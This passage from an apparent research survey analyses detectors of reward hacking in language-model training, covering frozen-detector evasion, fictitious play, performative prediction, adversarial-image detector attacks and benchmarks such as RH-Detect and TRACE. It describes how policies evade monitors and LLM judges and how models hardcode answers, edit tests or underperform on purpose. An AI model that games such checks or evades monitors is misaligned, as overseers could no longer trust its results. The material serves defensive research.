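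Training against a frozen detector gives a policy no incentive to stop at the second row. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) proves that a generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the outputs with the most favourable scores. Such overshooting could explain why the AUC of Jiang and colleagues' word-count classifier fell to 0.14. Reversing the classifier's ranking would have given an AUC of 0.86, but only someone with fresh labels would have known to reverse it.

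An image generator has succeeded when its discriminator is stuck at ½, because the generated images then have the same distribution as the real ones. But if the full text of a response determines whether it is an exploit, exploits and honest responses cannot have the same distribution, because no text can be both. They can match only in the features that the detector uses, so a detector with other features, or a hidden test, may still separate them.

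Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator converges to the real distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator update and those updates are small enough. They warn against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator, as happens when the detector is frozen.

### Forgetting old exploits

Retraining on only the latest exploits can produce a cycle. In the example with two exploits, a detector that checks for A drives the policy to B. Retraining on B makes the detector drop its check for A, and the policy can go back to A. If the policy switches exploits after each retraining, the detector never catches anything, even though each version classified its own training data perfectly.

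Dalvi and colleagues saw something similar when they ran their spam game for many rounds. Spammers added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. The next filter learned that these words now appeared in spam, so the spammers dropped them, and a round later the filter again associated them with legitimate mail. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

Training a neural network on new data can also erase what it learned from old data. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) points out that a discriminator trained only on current images eventually loses its ability to recognise earlier ones, so the generator can go back to producing them. According to *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), this can happen when the features that identify the current images do not identify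 the earlier ones.

Fictitious play avoids the cycle by having each player choose the best reply to all of the opponent's past moves, weighted by how often each was used, instead of to the last move alone. George Brown proposed this procedure, and Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that it converges in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the example, a random mixture of the detector's past checks eventually catches the exploit about half the time, whichever one the policy uses. The result applies to the mixture and not to the latest detector, which still makes only one check.

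In *Fictitious GAN*, Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to image generators by training each network against a mixture of the other's earlier versions. They proved that the generators' output converges to the real distribution, but again only when averaged over all versions.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), so that four times as many rounds would halve it. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved this for cases where an adversary breaks ties between equally good moves. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, removed that condition. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k). Halving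 the error takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 moves (k = 4) and 1,024 times as many with 116 moves (k = 10). These games are specially constructed, and a real detector may do much better, particularly if it has the capacity to learn every old exploit and still recognise new ones.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied retraining without assuming an opponent. A bank's prediction that a borrower will default can raise the interest rate and make default more likely, so the model changes the data it will later learn from. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining then repeats the step

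θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_current).

A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition for reaching such a model, with three constants:

- ε limits how strongly the data respond. When the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.
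- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. (It has nothing to do with the KL price, also written β.)
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. Here ε bounds how far the data distribution shifts per unit change in the model's parameters, β measures the smoothness of the loss, and γ measures its strong convexity. If ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model at an exponential rate. For larger ε, it may never converge.

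A detector with a single parameter shows both cases. Suppose θ is its estimate of how many lines of comments an exploit contains, and it classifies responses with more than θ lines as honest. The policy responds to a higher θ by adding comments, so that the average exploit has 10 + m(θ − 10) lines of them. Retraining with squared error sets θ to this new average. β and γ are equal for this loss, so the condition is ε < 1, and ε equals m when m is positive.

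| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 10.125 |
| m = 1.5 | 12 | 13 | 14.5 | 16.75 | 20.125 |

At slope 0.5, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable value of 10, while at slope 1.5 each round increases it by half. If the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

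Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone.

Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021) note that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces. For example, if exploits match honest responses in every feature a detector uses, a detector that gives every response a score of ½ is stable but can't distinguish the two.

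### Do the assumptions fit a language model?

Dalvi and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues assume that the classifier's designer knows how much the opponent loses by making each change. When training includes a KL term, developers can calculate the penalty a policy incurs for producing responses that were rare at the start. Always giving a response that initially had a one-in-a-million chance incurs a penalty of 13.8 times the KL coefficient, or about 1.4 reward points when the coefficient is 0.1. Developers can calculate this only for responses they already have, and the exploits that matter most are the ones nobody has thought of. One way to find them is to train a second policy to search for exploits, as Beigi and colleagues do in their Hacker-Auditor algorithm. The benefit of cheating also varies with the difficulty of the problem. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) allows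 the value of acceptance to vary, but someone still has to know how much it varies.

Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires a weak response to the detector, and reinforcement learning can produce a very strong one. If a policy chooses between two outputs, raising the detector's score for one of them can lower that output's probability at a rate of up to λ/4 divided by the KL coefficient, according to the formula for the optimal policy. With λ = 1, the maximum rate is 0.25 at a KL coefficient of 1 and 2.5 at a KL coefficient of 0.1. If the distance between the two outputs is set to 1, these rates correspond to ε, and the second is well above the limit of 1 in the comment example. Updating the detector often would give the policy less time to change between updates. But the theory also assumes that a given detector always leads to the same data, whereas a policy in mid-training responds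 to a detector differently depending on what it has already learned.

A neural network's loss also generally lacks the required curvature as a function of the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits a policy that receives only the detector's scores, but the policy's response must still be limited.

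All these models also assume that at least some of the data is labelled correctly. Training an image generator provides correct labels automatically, because the program records which images it generated. Developers have no such record for exploits, and labelling errors are most likely for new ones. Suppose the policy discovers a kind of response that is always an exploit, and the labelling process marks 90% of the examples as honest. A detector retrained on those labels would learn to give such responses a 90% probability of being honest. More examples labelled this way would only bring its estimate closer to 90%, and under gating those exploits would keep most of their reward.

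## Detectors of adversarial images across successive attacks

An adversarial image is a picture with small, deliberate changes, often invisible to people, that make a neural network misclassify it. Since 2017, researchers have built detectors for such images and then tried to evade them, which provides direct evidence of how well a frozen detector works when someone optimises against it. An altered image corresponds to an exploit, an unaltered image to an honest response, and each attack method to a generation of exploits. The last comparison is loose, because researchers usually tested several attack methods side by side, whereas security data comes in date order.

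Researchers first tried to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly. Most of those defences failed, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and researchers then turned to detection. Detection seemed easier and would still be useful, because a partly automated car that recognised a manipulated image could hand control to a person.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of attacker. A static attacker doesn't know about the detector and tries only to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attacker knows about it and designs images to fool both. A static test therefore measures how well a detector recognises images not designed to evade it, and an adaptive test measures whether an attacker can find images it misses.

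### A detector that reads hidden layers

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the hidden layers of an image classifier. The classifier was 91.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They froze the classifier, made an adversarial version of each of 45,000 training images, and trained the detector to tell altered images from unaltered ones. Half the images in each test set were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

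The experiments used three main attacks. The fast attack changes the image in a single step, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The iterative attack takes ten smaller steps. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest boundary between two classes and stops once the label changes. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every static attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

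Those figures come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack. Detectors transferred unevenly to other attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterative attack also caught the weaker fast attack, but detectors trained on the fast attack did poorly on the iterative one. A detector trained on small changes to images worked reasonably well on larger ones, but not the other way round. Detectors trained on DeepFool, a relatively strong attack, transferred poorly to the others, which weakens the other results' support for training on the strongest attack available.

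A second experiment used a different network and ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and gave the opposite result for DeepFool. The table shows each detector's accuracy. L∞ attacks limit or minimise the largest change to any one colour value, and L2 attacks limit or minimise the overall size of the change.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Fast | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
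|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Here the detectors trained on DeepFool were at least 81% accurate on every attack tested. The detector trained on the iterative L2 attack was 90% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on its L∞ version. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Their CIFAR-10 results for DeepFool don't fit the stronger-to-weaker pattern, so the strength of the training attack doesn't reliably predict which other attacks a detector will catch.

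### Training against an attacker that knows the detector

Metzen and colleagues also tested a "dynamic adversary", an adaptive attacker with access to the detector's gradients. One setting controlled how much the attack focused on fooling the detector rather than the classifier. Even when it could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack found images that fooled both networks. At two intermediate settings, the frozen detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's was below 30%.

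Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector against this adversary. The attack altered each batch of training images anew to target the current version of the detector, with the setting chosen at random. The detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every setting. They had recognised a risk that the two sides would oscillate and the detector would unlearn old attacks, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters did, but training converged stably. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the result does not show how the detector would perform against a better one.

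### Ten detectors tested again

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, rebuilding most of them because the original code was unavailable. They first tested the detectors with an attack that didn't account for them but was stronger than those used in most of the original papers. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had believed. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to evade the detectors too, it defeated all ten. Five added no protection, three made the attacker change the images slightly more, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

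Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested their own copy of it against a stronger static attack, which was not aimed at the detector. The copy caught 81% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of the normal ones. If 1% of images were adversarial, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. Part of this decline may be due to the copy rather than the design, because Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train. When they aimed the attack at the detector, the detector failed completely. The attack had to change the images 34% more than it did without a detector, but they still looked the same as the originals. By their description, they trained the copy on a fixed set of adversarial images, so the result doesn't cover the version trained against a dynamic adversary, which adapts to the detector.

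Some detectors had passed static tests for reasons that had little to do with adversarial images. One looked for unusual patterns of variation across the pixels. It worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the border pixels in those images are almost always exactly zero and the attacks tended to change them. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and original images. A second detector measured how closely an image's hidden-layer output resembled the outputs of training images from the same class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images looked more typical than their originals 80% of the time, so the detector usually ranked the two in the wrong order, even though nobody had tried to evade it.

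The most robust of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. In the static test on CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner's first targeted attack failed, with the detector still catching 60%. They then revised the attack to allow for the randomness, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the revised attack had to change the image about five times as much, but the change was still invisible.

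Randomness therefore made the attacker's task harder than any other method did, which fits the theoretical advantage of random checks. Had Carlini and Wagner stopped after their failed first attack, they would have reported a detector with 60% recall under adaptive attack. Good scores in other studies may likewise only mean that the attack was poor, although an adaptive test can show that a detector fails.

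Keeping a detector's parameters secret did not help much. In another test, the attacker knew how the defender had trained the detector but had to train a copy on different data. On MNIST, 84% of the images that evaded the copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector also evaded the original, and larger changes to the images raised this to 98%.

### Combined detectors

Warren He and colleagues tested whether combined detectors would cover each other's blind spots, and evaded all three combined defences for every image they tried. One defence compared the classifier's predictions on an image with its predictions on two simplified versions, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. On MNIST, evading this combination took 23% more change to the image than evading the stronger method alone. Evading another defence, which combined classifiers specialising in commonly confused digits, took 81% more change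 than evading a single classifier.

The third combined three detectors designed independently by different groups: one that uses the image itself as input, Metzen and colleagues' hidden-layer detector, and the one that measures how typical the hidden-layer output is. The combination flagged an image as adversarial if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, the average change an attack needed rose from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three (in L2 distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1), which was still imperceptible.

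To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues made images to evade one detector at a time and checked how often those images also evaded the others.

| Images made to evade ↓ | Evade the image detector | Evade the hidden-layer detector | Evade the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

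They conclude that evasion often transfers, which makes the attacker's job easier. But the typicality detector may have missed most of the images behind the 96% and 92% anyway, because Carlini and Wagner found it useless on CIFAR-10 even in a static test. The percentages are also based on at most 100 images.

The table is relevant to held-out detectors, which developers use to check a policy trained against a different detector. The hidden-layer detector would still have caught 82% of the images made to evade the typicality detector, but the typicality detector would have caught only 8% of those made to evade the hidden-layer detector. A held-out detector is therefore useful only if it works on its own and doesn't share too many blind spots with the detector used in training. The same concern applies to LLM judges, since evasion can carry over from one judge to another.

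### Evidence that detectors can transfer

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that detectors trained on one attack also worked on others. They attacked classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Changing each colour value by at most 1 in 255 often reduced the classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero. But a detector that used the classifier's hidden features had an AUC above 0.98 against all four attacks, and detectors trained on one attack had an AUC of 1.00 on the other three, for all three kinds of image.

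They suggest that a medical classifier's hidden features are simple and respond mainly to a small diseased area. An attack makes the classifier respond to unrelated parts of the image, which makes the altered image easier to detect. This shift is less conspicuous in natural photographs, where the same types of detector often had an AUC below 0.80 against some attacks.

The perfect score probably overstates how well the detectors transfer, because Ma and colleagues trained and tested on the same underlying images and changed only the attack. When they tested on new skin photographs instead, the detector's AUC against the fast attack was 0.987, even though it had trained on that attack. The repeated images probably explain why an unfamiliar attack appeared easier to catch than a familiar one. None of the attacks targeted the detector, and Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack concentrated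 on the diseased area might fool both networks.

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) tested adaptive attacks in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. Their detector follows an image through the network and records the size and direction of the change that each block of layers makes. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) then classifies the image from these measurements. The researchers compared this detector with one that uses statistical properties of the image itself. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

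| | Trained and tested on the fast attack | Trained and tested on DeepFool | Trained on the fast attack, tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport detector | 97.1% | 99.98% | 91.0% |
| Image-statistics detector | 94.6% | 99.8% | 51.4% |

Both detectors recognised DeepFool almost perfectly after training on examples of it. Without such examples, one still worked well, but the image-statistics detector performed close to chance. Their similar scores on familiar attacks did not predict this difference. The image-statistics detector did transfer to two close variants of the fast attack, with 92% and 94% accuracy, so testing on those alone would also have been misleading.

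Improving detection of familiar attacks sometimes made detection of unfamiliar ones worse. Karkar and colleagues trained some classifiers with an extra term that keeps the changes between layers small. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, this raised the transport detector's accuracy on familiar attacks by about one percentage point on average. But when the detector was trained only on the fast attack, the extra term lowered its accuracy on one unfamiliar attack from 92% to 72%. They argue that the term makes the features less varied on the attack seen in training, which hurts generalisation.

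In the adaptive tests, Karkar and colleagues started with adversarial images that the detector had caught and measured how many an attacker could alter to evade it. An attacker who learned only whether the detector had flagged an image succeeded with 6.8% of these images. One who also knew which features the detector used succeeded with 14%. Since the detector had initially caught nearly all successful adversarial images, the researchers conclude that detection rates fell to about 85% at worst.

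That figure applies only to the classifier trained with the extra term. On an ordinary classifier, even the less informed attacker succeeded with 16.5% of 1,700 images, and Karkar and colleagues don't report how the better-informed attacker did. They also say the second attack could probably be improved, for instance with methods designed for random forests. A random forest has no usable gradients, so the attacks had to work around it, which may account for much of the apparent robustness. The detector may be much better than the ones that failed in 2017, but the first attack on the randomised detector also looked unsuccessful until Carlini and Wagner changed the attack.

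### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge such claims without designing a new attack. He considers detectors that either label an image or reject it. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. He proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image.

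Suppose an attacker has changed an image x into x′, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier runs the detector on x′ and uses the detector's label if it accepts x′. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for that image must be correct.

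For example, suppose images lie on a line, with a picture of a cat at 0, and ε is 8. The detector labels everything between −3 and 3 as a cat and rejects everything else between −8 and 8. If the attacker moves the picture to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds accepted images only between 0 and 3, all labelled "cat". Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

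Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image if the classifier labels another image within ε/2 of it differently. It may reject some unaltered images, so its ordinary accuracy can be lower than the classifier's.

The search is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim of robust detection should therefore be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification. On CIFAR-10, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published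 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

The theorem does not rule out robust detection, and it does not cover static tests, where detectors can do very well. It also depends on the worst case within the allowed distance, so a detector may keep high recall for a long time against an attacker that rarely finds that case.

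### Reusing a detector after the network changes

Researchers are still looking for signals that depend less on a particular attack. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) cite two detectors from 2025, one that compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second model and one that looks for sudden changes between layers. They also study what happens to a detector that reads hidden layers when developers replace the classifier.

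Their detector compares features from four stages of the classifier to produce a score. They trained it on one classifier, then froze its core and trained only an adapter for the new classifier's features. The adapter also uses the old classifier's features for the same image as a reference, so both classifiers must run. They tested the detector on three datasets and three changes of classifier, using four attacks aimed at both classifier and detector, and repeated each test with three random seeds.

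The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. Reusing the old detector without training an adapter gave 0.299. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the low score to the mismatch between the two classifiers' features. The attacks may also have contributed, since they optimised altered images to look unaltered, which can push AUC below 0.5.

What the old detector had learned helped with a new classifier only when there were enough fresh labelled examples to translate the features. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, a detector trained from scratch did better than the adapted one, with an AUC of 0.789 against 0.764. With 5% or more, the adapted detector was better on average, though on one of the three datasets it needed 25%.

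The adaptive tests here are stronger than those in most of the early detection papers, but they are not conclusive. Every attack weighted fooling the classifier and fooling the detector equally, whereas Metzen and colleagues had found that their frozen detector was much weaker at some weightings than at others. The adapted detector also had a lower AUC against a one-step attack (0.836) than against a 100-step attack (0.912). More steps should allow better evasion, so the 100-step attack may have been optimized mostly for fooling the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that they tested a fixed set of attacks and call for stronger ones.

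### From altered images to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, as with adversarial images, a detector can do well in a static test and fail once something optimises against it, as Jiang and colleagues' word-count classifier did. Weak adaptive tests can also mislead in both settings. In reinforcement learning, a short training run may miss an evasion that a longer one would find.

An image attacker usually has to stay close to an original picture, which also guarantees that the correct label stays the same, whereas a policy can write an entirely new response. The KL term penalizes large shifts in probability, but it does not require an exploit to resemble any honest solution. Tramèr's result does not transfer directly to exploit detectors because its proof requires a distance within which the correct answer cannot change. Program code has no obvious equivalent, since changing one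 character can break a correct solution.

A policy can also earn its reward by solving the problem honestly, whereas an image attacker who leaves the image unaltered achieves nothing. When Metzen and colleagues tested their detectors against the dynamic adversary, they excluded images that failed to fool the classifier. Experiments on images show whether evasion is possible, but they can't show how often a penalty would lead a model to stop cheating rather than evade the detector.

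Image attacks also search separately for each picture. Karkar and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 evaluations per image, so attacking ten images could take 100,000 evaluations, almost as many as the 102,400 responses in one of Wong and colleagues' training runs. A policy has to use one set of parameters for all prompts, so an evasion that works on only one prompt is nearly useless. But once training finds an evasion that works across many prompts, the policy can use it on new prompts without further search.

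Most of the successful image attacks used the detector's gradients, while a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning receives only a score. In the closest test on images, Karkar and colleagues' attacker learned only whether the detector had flagged each image, and the detector kept most of its recall. This agrees with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward-only runs. But withholding gradients is not a dependable defence, because Carlini and Wagner's attacker evaded detectors by practising on a copy.

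Finally, image attacks leave the classifier unchanged, whereas training a policy changes the network whose activations a probe reads. *GraphRectify* is closer to this case, but it replaces one network with another trained separately, a much larger change than drift within a single training run. A probe may therefore keep more of its signal than the 0.299 for direct reuse suggests, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detector did even after direct backpropagation.

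## Detecting reward hacks from unfamiliar sources

Researchers test a detector on unfamiliar exploits by giving it examples from a new dataset, task or model. These static tests show whether a detector used only for monitoring is likely to keep working when new kinds of exploit appear.

### Judges without training examples

*RH-Detect* (October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 entries covering six categories of behaviour: gaming a style metric (e.g. by padding an answer), sycophancy, passing a check without solving the problem, interfering with the test environment, rewriting the code that computes the reward, and deception.

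The main experiment used six of the eleven datasets, leaving out two that were multiple-choice, one with restricted access and two that arrived too late. This left 5,021 responses, each with its prompt. Six inexpensive language models read each transcript, without examples or any information about its source, and estimated the probability that it contained reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUC, 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 0.960. With a threshold of 50%, both were about 93% accurate. GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of only 0.817 and flagged 35% of honest responses.

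These figures pool all the sources, so a judge gets credit for ranking an obvious exploit from one dataset above an obviously honest response from another. Computing AUC within each source and then averaging gives 0.943 for Qwen and 0.951 for Gemini, which reverses their ranking.

Pooling the figures also obscures a weakness on two datasets of long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. MALT is a collection of agent transcripts from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and TRACE is a set of simulated coding sessions.

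| Judge | Accuracy, other four sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | AUC, other four sources | AUC, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The four strongest judges with results on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT's tool-use sessions. (The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before the MALT test.) Most of the loss came from missed exploits, as recall fell by 25 to 28 points. The real gap may be larger because the test excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. All 153 of these came from MALT, where they made up over a quarter of the entries.

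Length may be part of the explanation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. But *RH-Detect* used LLM judges, not probes, and its sources also differ in tasks, format and labelling, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

The labels may also affect detection scores. *RH-Detect* counts deliberate sabotage in MALT as reward hacking, including runs in which METR had told the model to underperform. Failing on purpose earns no reward, so it is not an exploit in the usual sense. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best judges had an AUC of 0.96 on reward hacking but 0.91 on deliberate underperformance, which often leaves no trace in the output.

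Judges do much better on simple exploits. The four strongest judges in *RH-Detect* were at least 98% accurate on rewritten reward code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested judges on programming problems where agents could hardcode answers or edit the tests. Two judges made no errors on the clearly specified problems, although the whole set contained only 12 confirmed exploits.

### Subtle exploits in TRACE

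*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a dataset of coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to let exploits emerge gradually and make them hard to spot. Three software engineers checked the sessions. Of the 517 that were kept, 249 contain no exploits and the rest contain exploits from a list of 54 types.

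The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% when it compared several. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is macro F1, not recall. Macro F1 averages two scores, one for exploits and one for honest sessions, each combining precision and recall. With TRACE's mix of sessions, flagging nothing would score about 33% and flipping a coin about 50%. A judge can score this low by flagging too few sessions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms but had very poor recall.

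These results are hard to reconcile with *RH-Detect*. Even if Qwen 3.5 Flash made no mistakes on MALT, its combined accuracy implies that it classified at least 64% of the TRACE sessions correctly. That would give a macro F1 of at least 57%, well above GPT-5.2's 45% on single sessions. The two studies used different prompts, and *RH-Detect* asked for a probability, so the prompt may matter as much as the model.

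Comparing sessions helped every judge, and it helped more when most of the sessions were honest. This could be a problem during training if an exploit spreads until most responses to a prompt use it, because the judge would have few honest ones left for comparison.

Deshpande and colleagues also report that judges do poorly on exploits that depend on context, such as misuse of tools or leaked information. When judges flagged one of these exploits, they identified its type correctly far less often than when they flagged an edited test. This measure leaves out exploits that the judges didn't flag, so it doesn't show how many of each type they missed. A manual review found that judges often cleared an exploit because the simulated user had accepted the result.

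### Detection without the model's reasoning

A judge may recognise an unfamiliar exploit only because the model describes what it is doing. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,632 exploits from 331 command-line tasks, produced by three models that had been told to look for ways around the tests. GPT-5.4 judged three versions of each exploit, and the researchers compared these scores with the ones it gave 2,352 honest runs.

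| What the judge read | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0.968 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.947 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.917 | 44% |

AUC fell by only 0.05, but recall almost halved. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a large loss at the strict thresholds developers need when exploits are rare.

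The first row is a poor baseline because the original transcripts still contain the instruction to hack, as Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. A classifier that only counted words in the first two actions also had an AUC of about 0.97. A fairer comparison is between the second and third rows, where AUC falls by 0.03 and recall by 18 points. The honest runs have the same average suspicion score in all three conditions, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues scored them only once, with their reasoning intact. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a judge would raise if it never saw any reasoning.

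Removing the reasoning affected other judges differently. It lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 in *RH-Detect*, about the same loss as in *Terminal Wrench*, but raised the AUC of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, from 0.779 to 0.849. METR found that access to reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, probably because the exploit is visible in the code.

Trained detectors can depend heavily on the reasoning in a transcript. Belenky and colleagues trained a small network on transcripts with reasoning, and its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 when they removed the reasoning at test time. A second network, trained on transcripts without reasoning, reached 0.763, so the actions contained some evidence that the first network had not learned to use.

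Detection accuracy also depended on which model wrote the exploit. Given only the actions, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.95 on its own exploits, 0.93 on Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.88 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A detector's accuracy can therefore change when developers replace the model it monitors, even if nobody has trained the new model to evade detection.

### Random splits and held-out sources

Researchers often test a classifier on a random set of labelled examples held out from training. The training and test examples then come from the same sources and share the same templates, formatting and labelling habits. The classifier can learn to recognise these patterns instead of the exploits.

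Suppose a benchmark draws equally on two sources, and 90% of responses from the first are exploits but only 10% from the second. A classifier that recognises only the source would have an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90 on a random split. On a third source it would have an AUC of 0.5. Source-held-out evaluation exposes this by training without one source and then testing on it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. The probes had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right, and a separate classifier could recognise the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A gap remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

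Detectors also score lower when they are tested on attack types or tasks left out of training. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a detector that used only metadata had an AUC of 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when the training and test data had no tasks in common. The detector had partly learned which tools each task normally uses.

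*RH-Detect* applied source-held-out evaluation to exploits. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response was an exploit, using five of the six sources, and tested it on the sixth. Besides MALT and TRACE, the sources were:

- Countdown-Code, arithmetic puzzles in which the model can rewrite the checker
- Jozdien, a set of code problems and literary questions
- Matonski, 50 computing problems with the expected answers in a readable file
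- School of Reward Hacks, short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable metric

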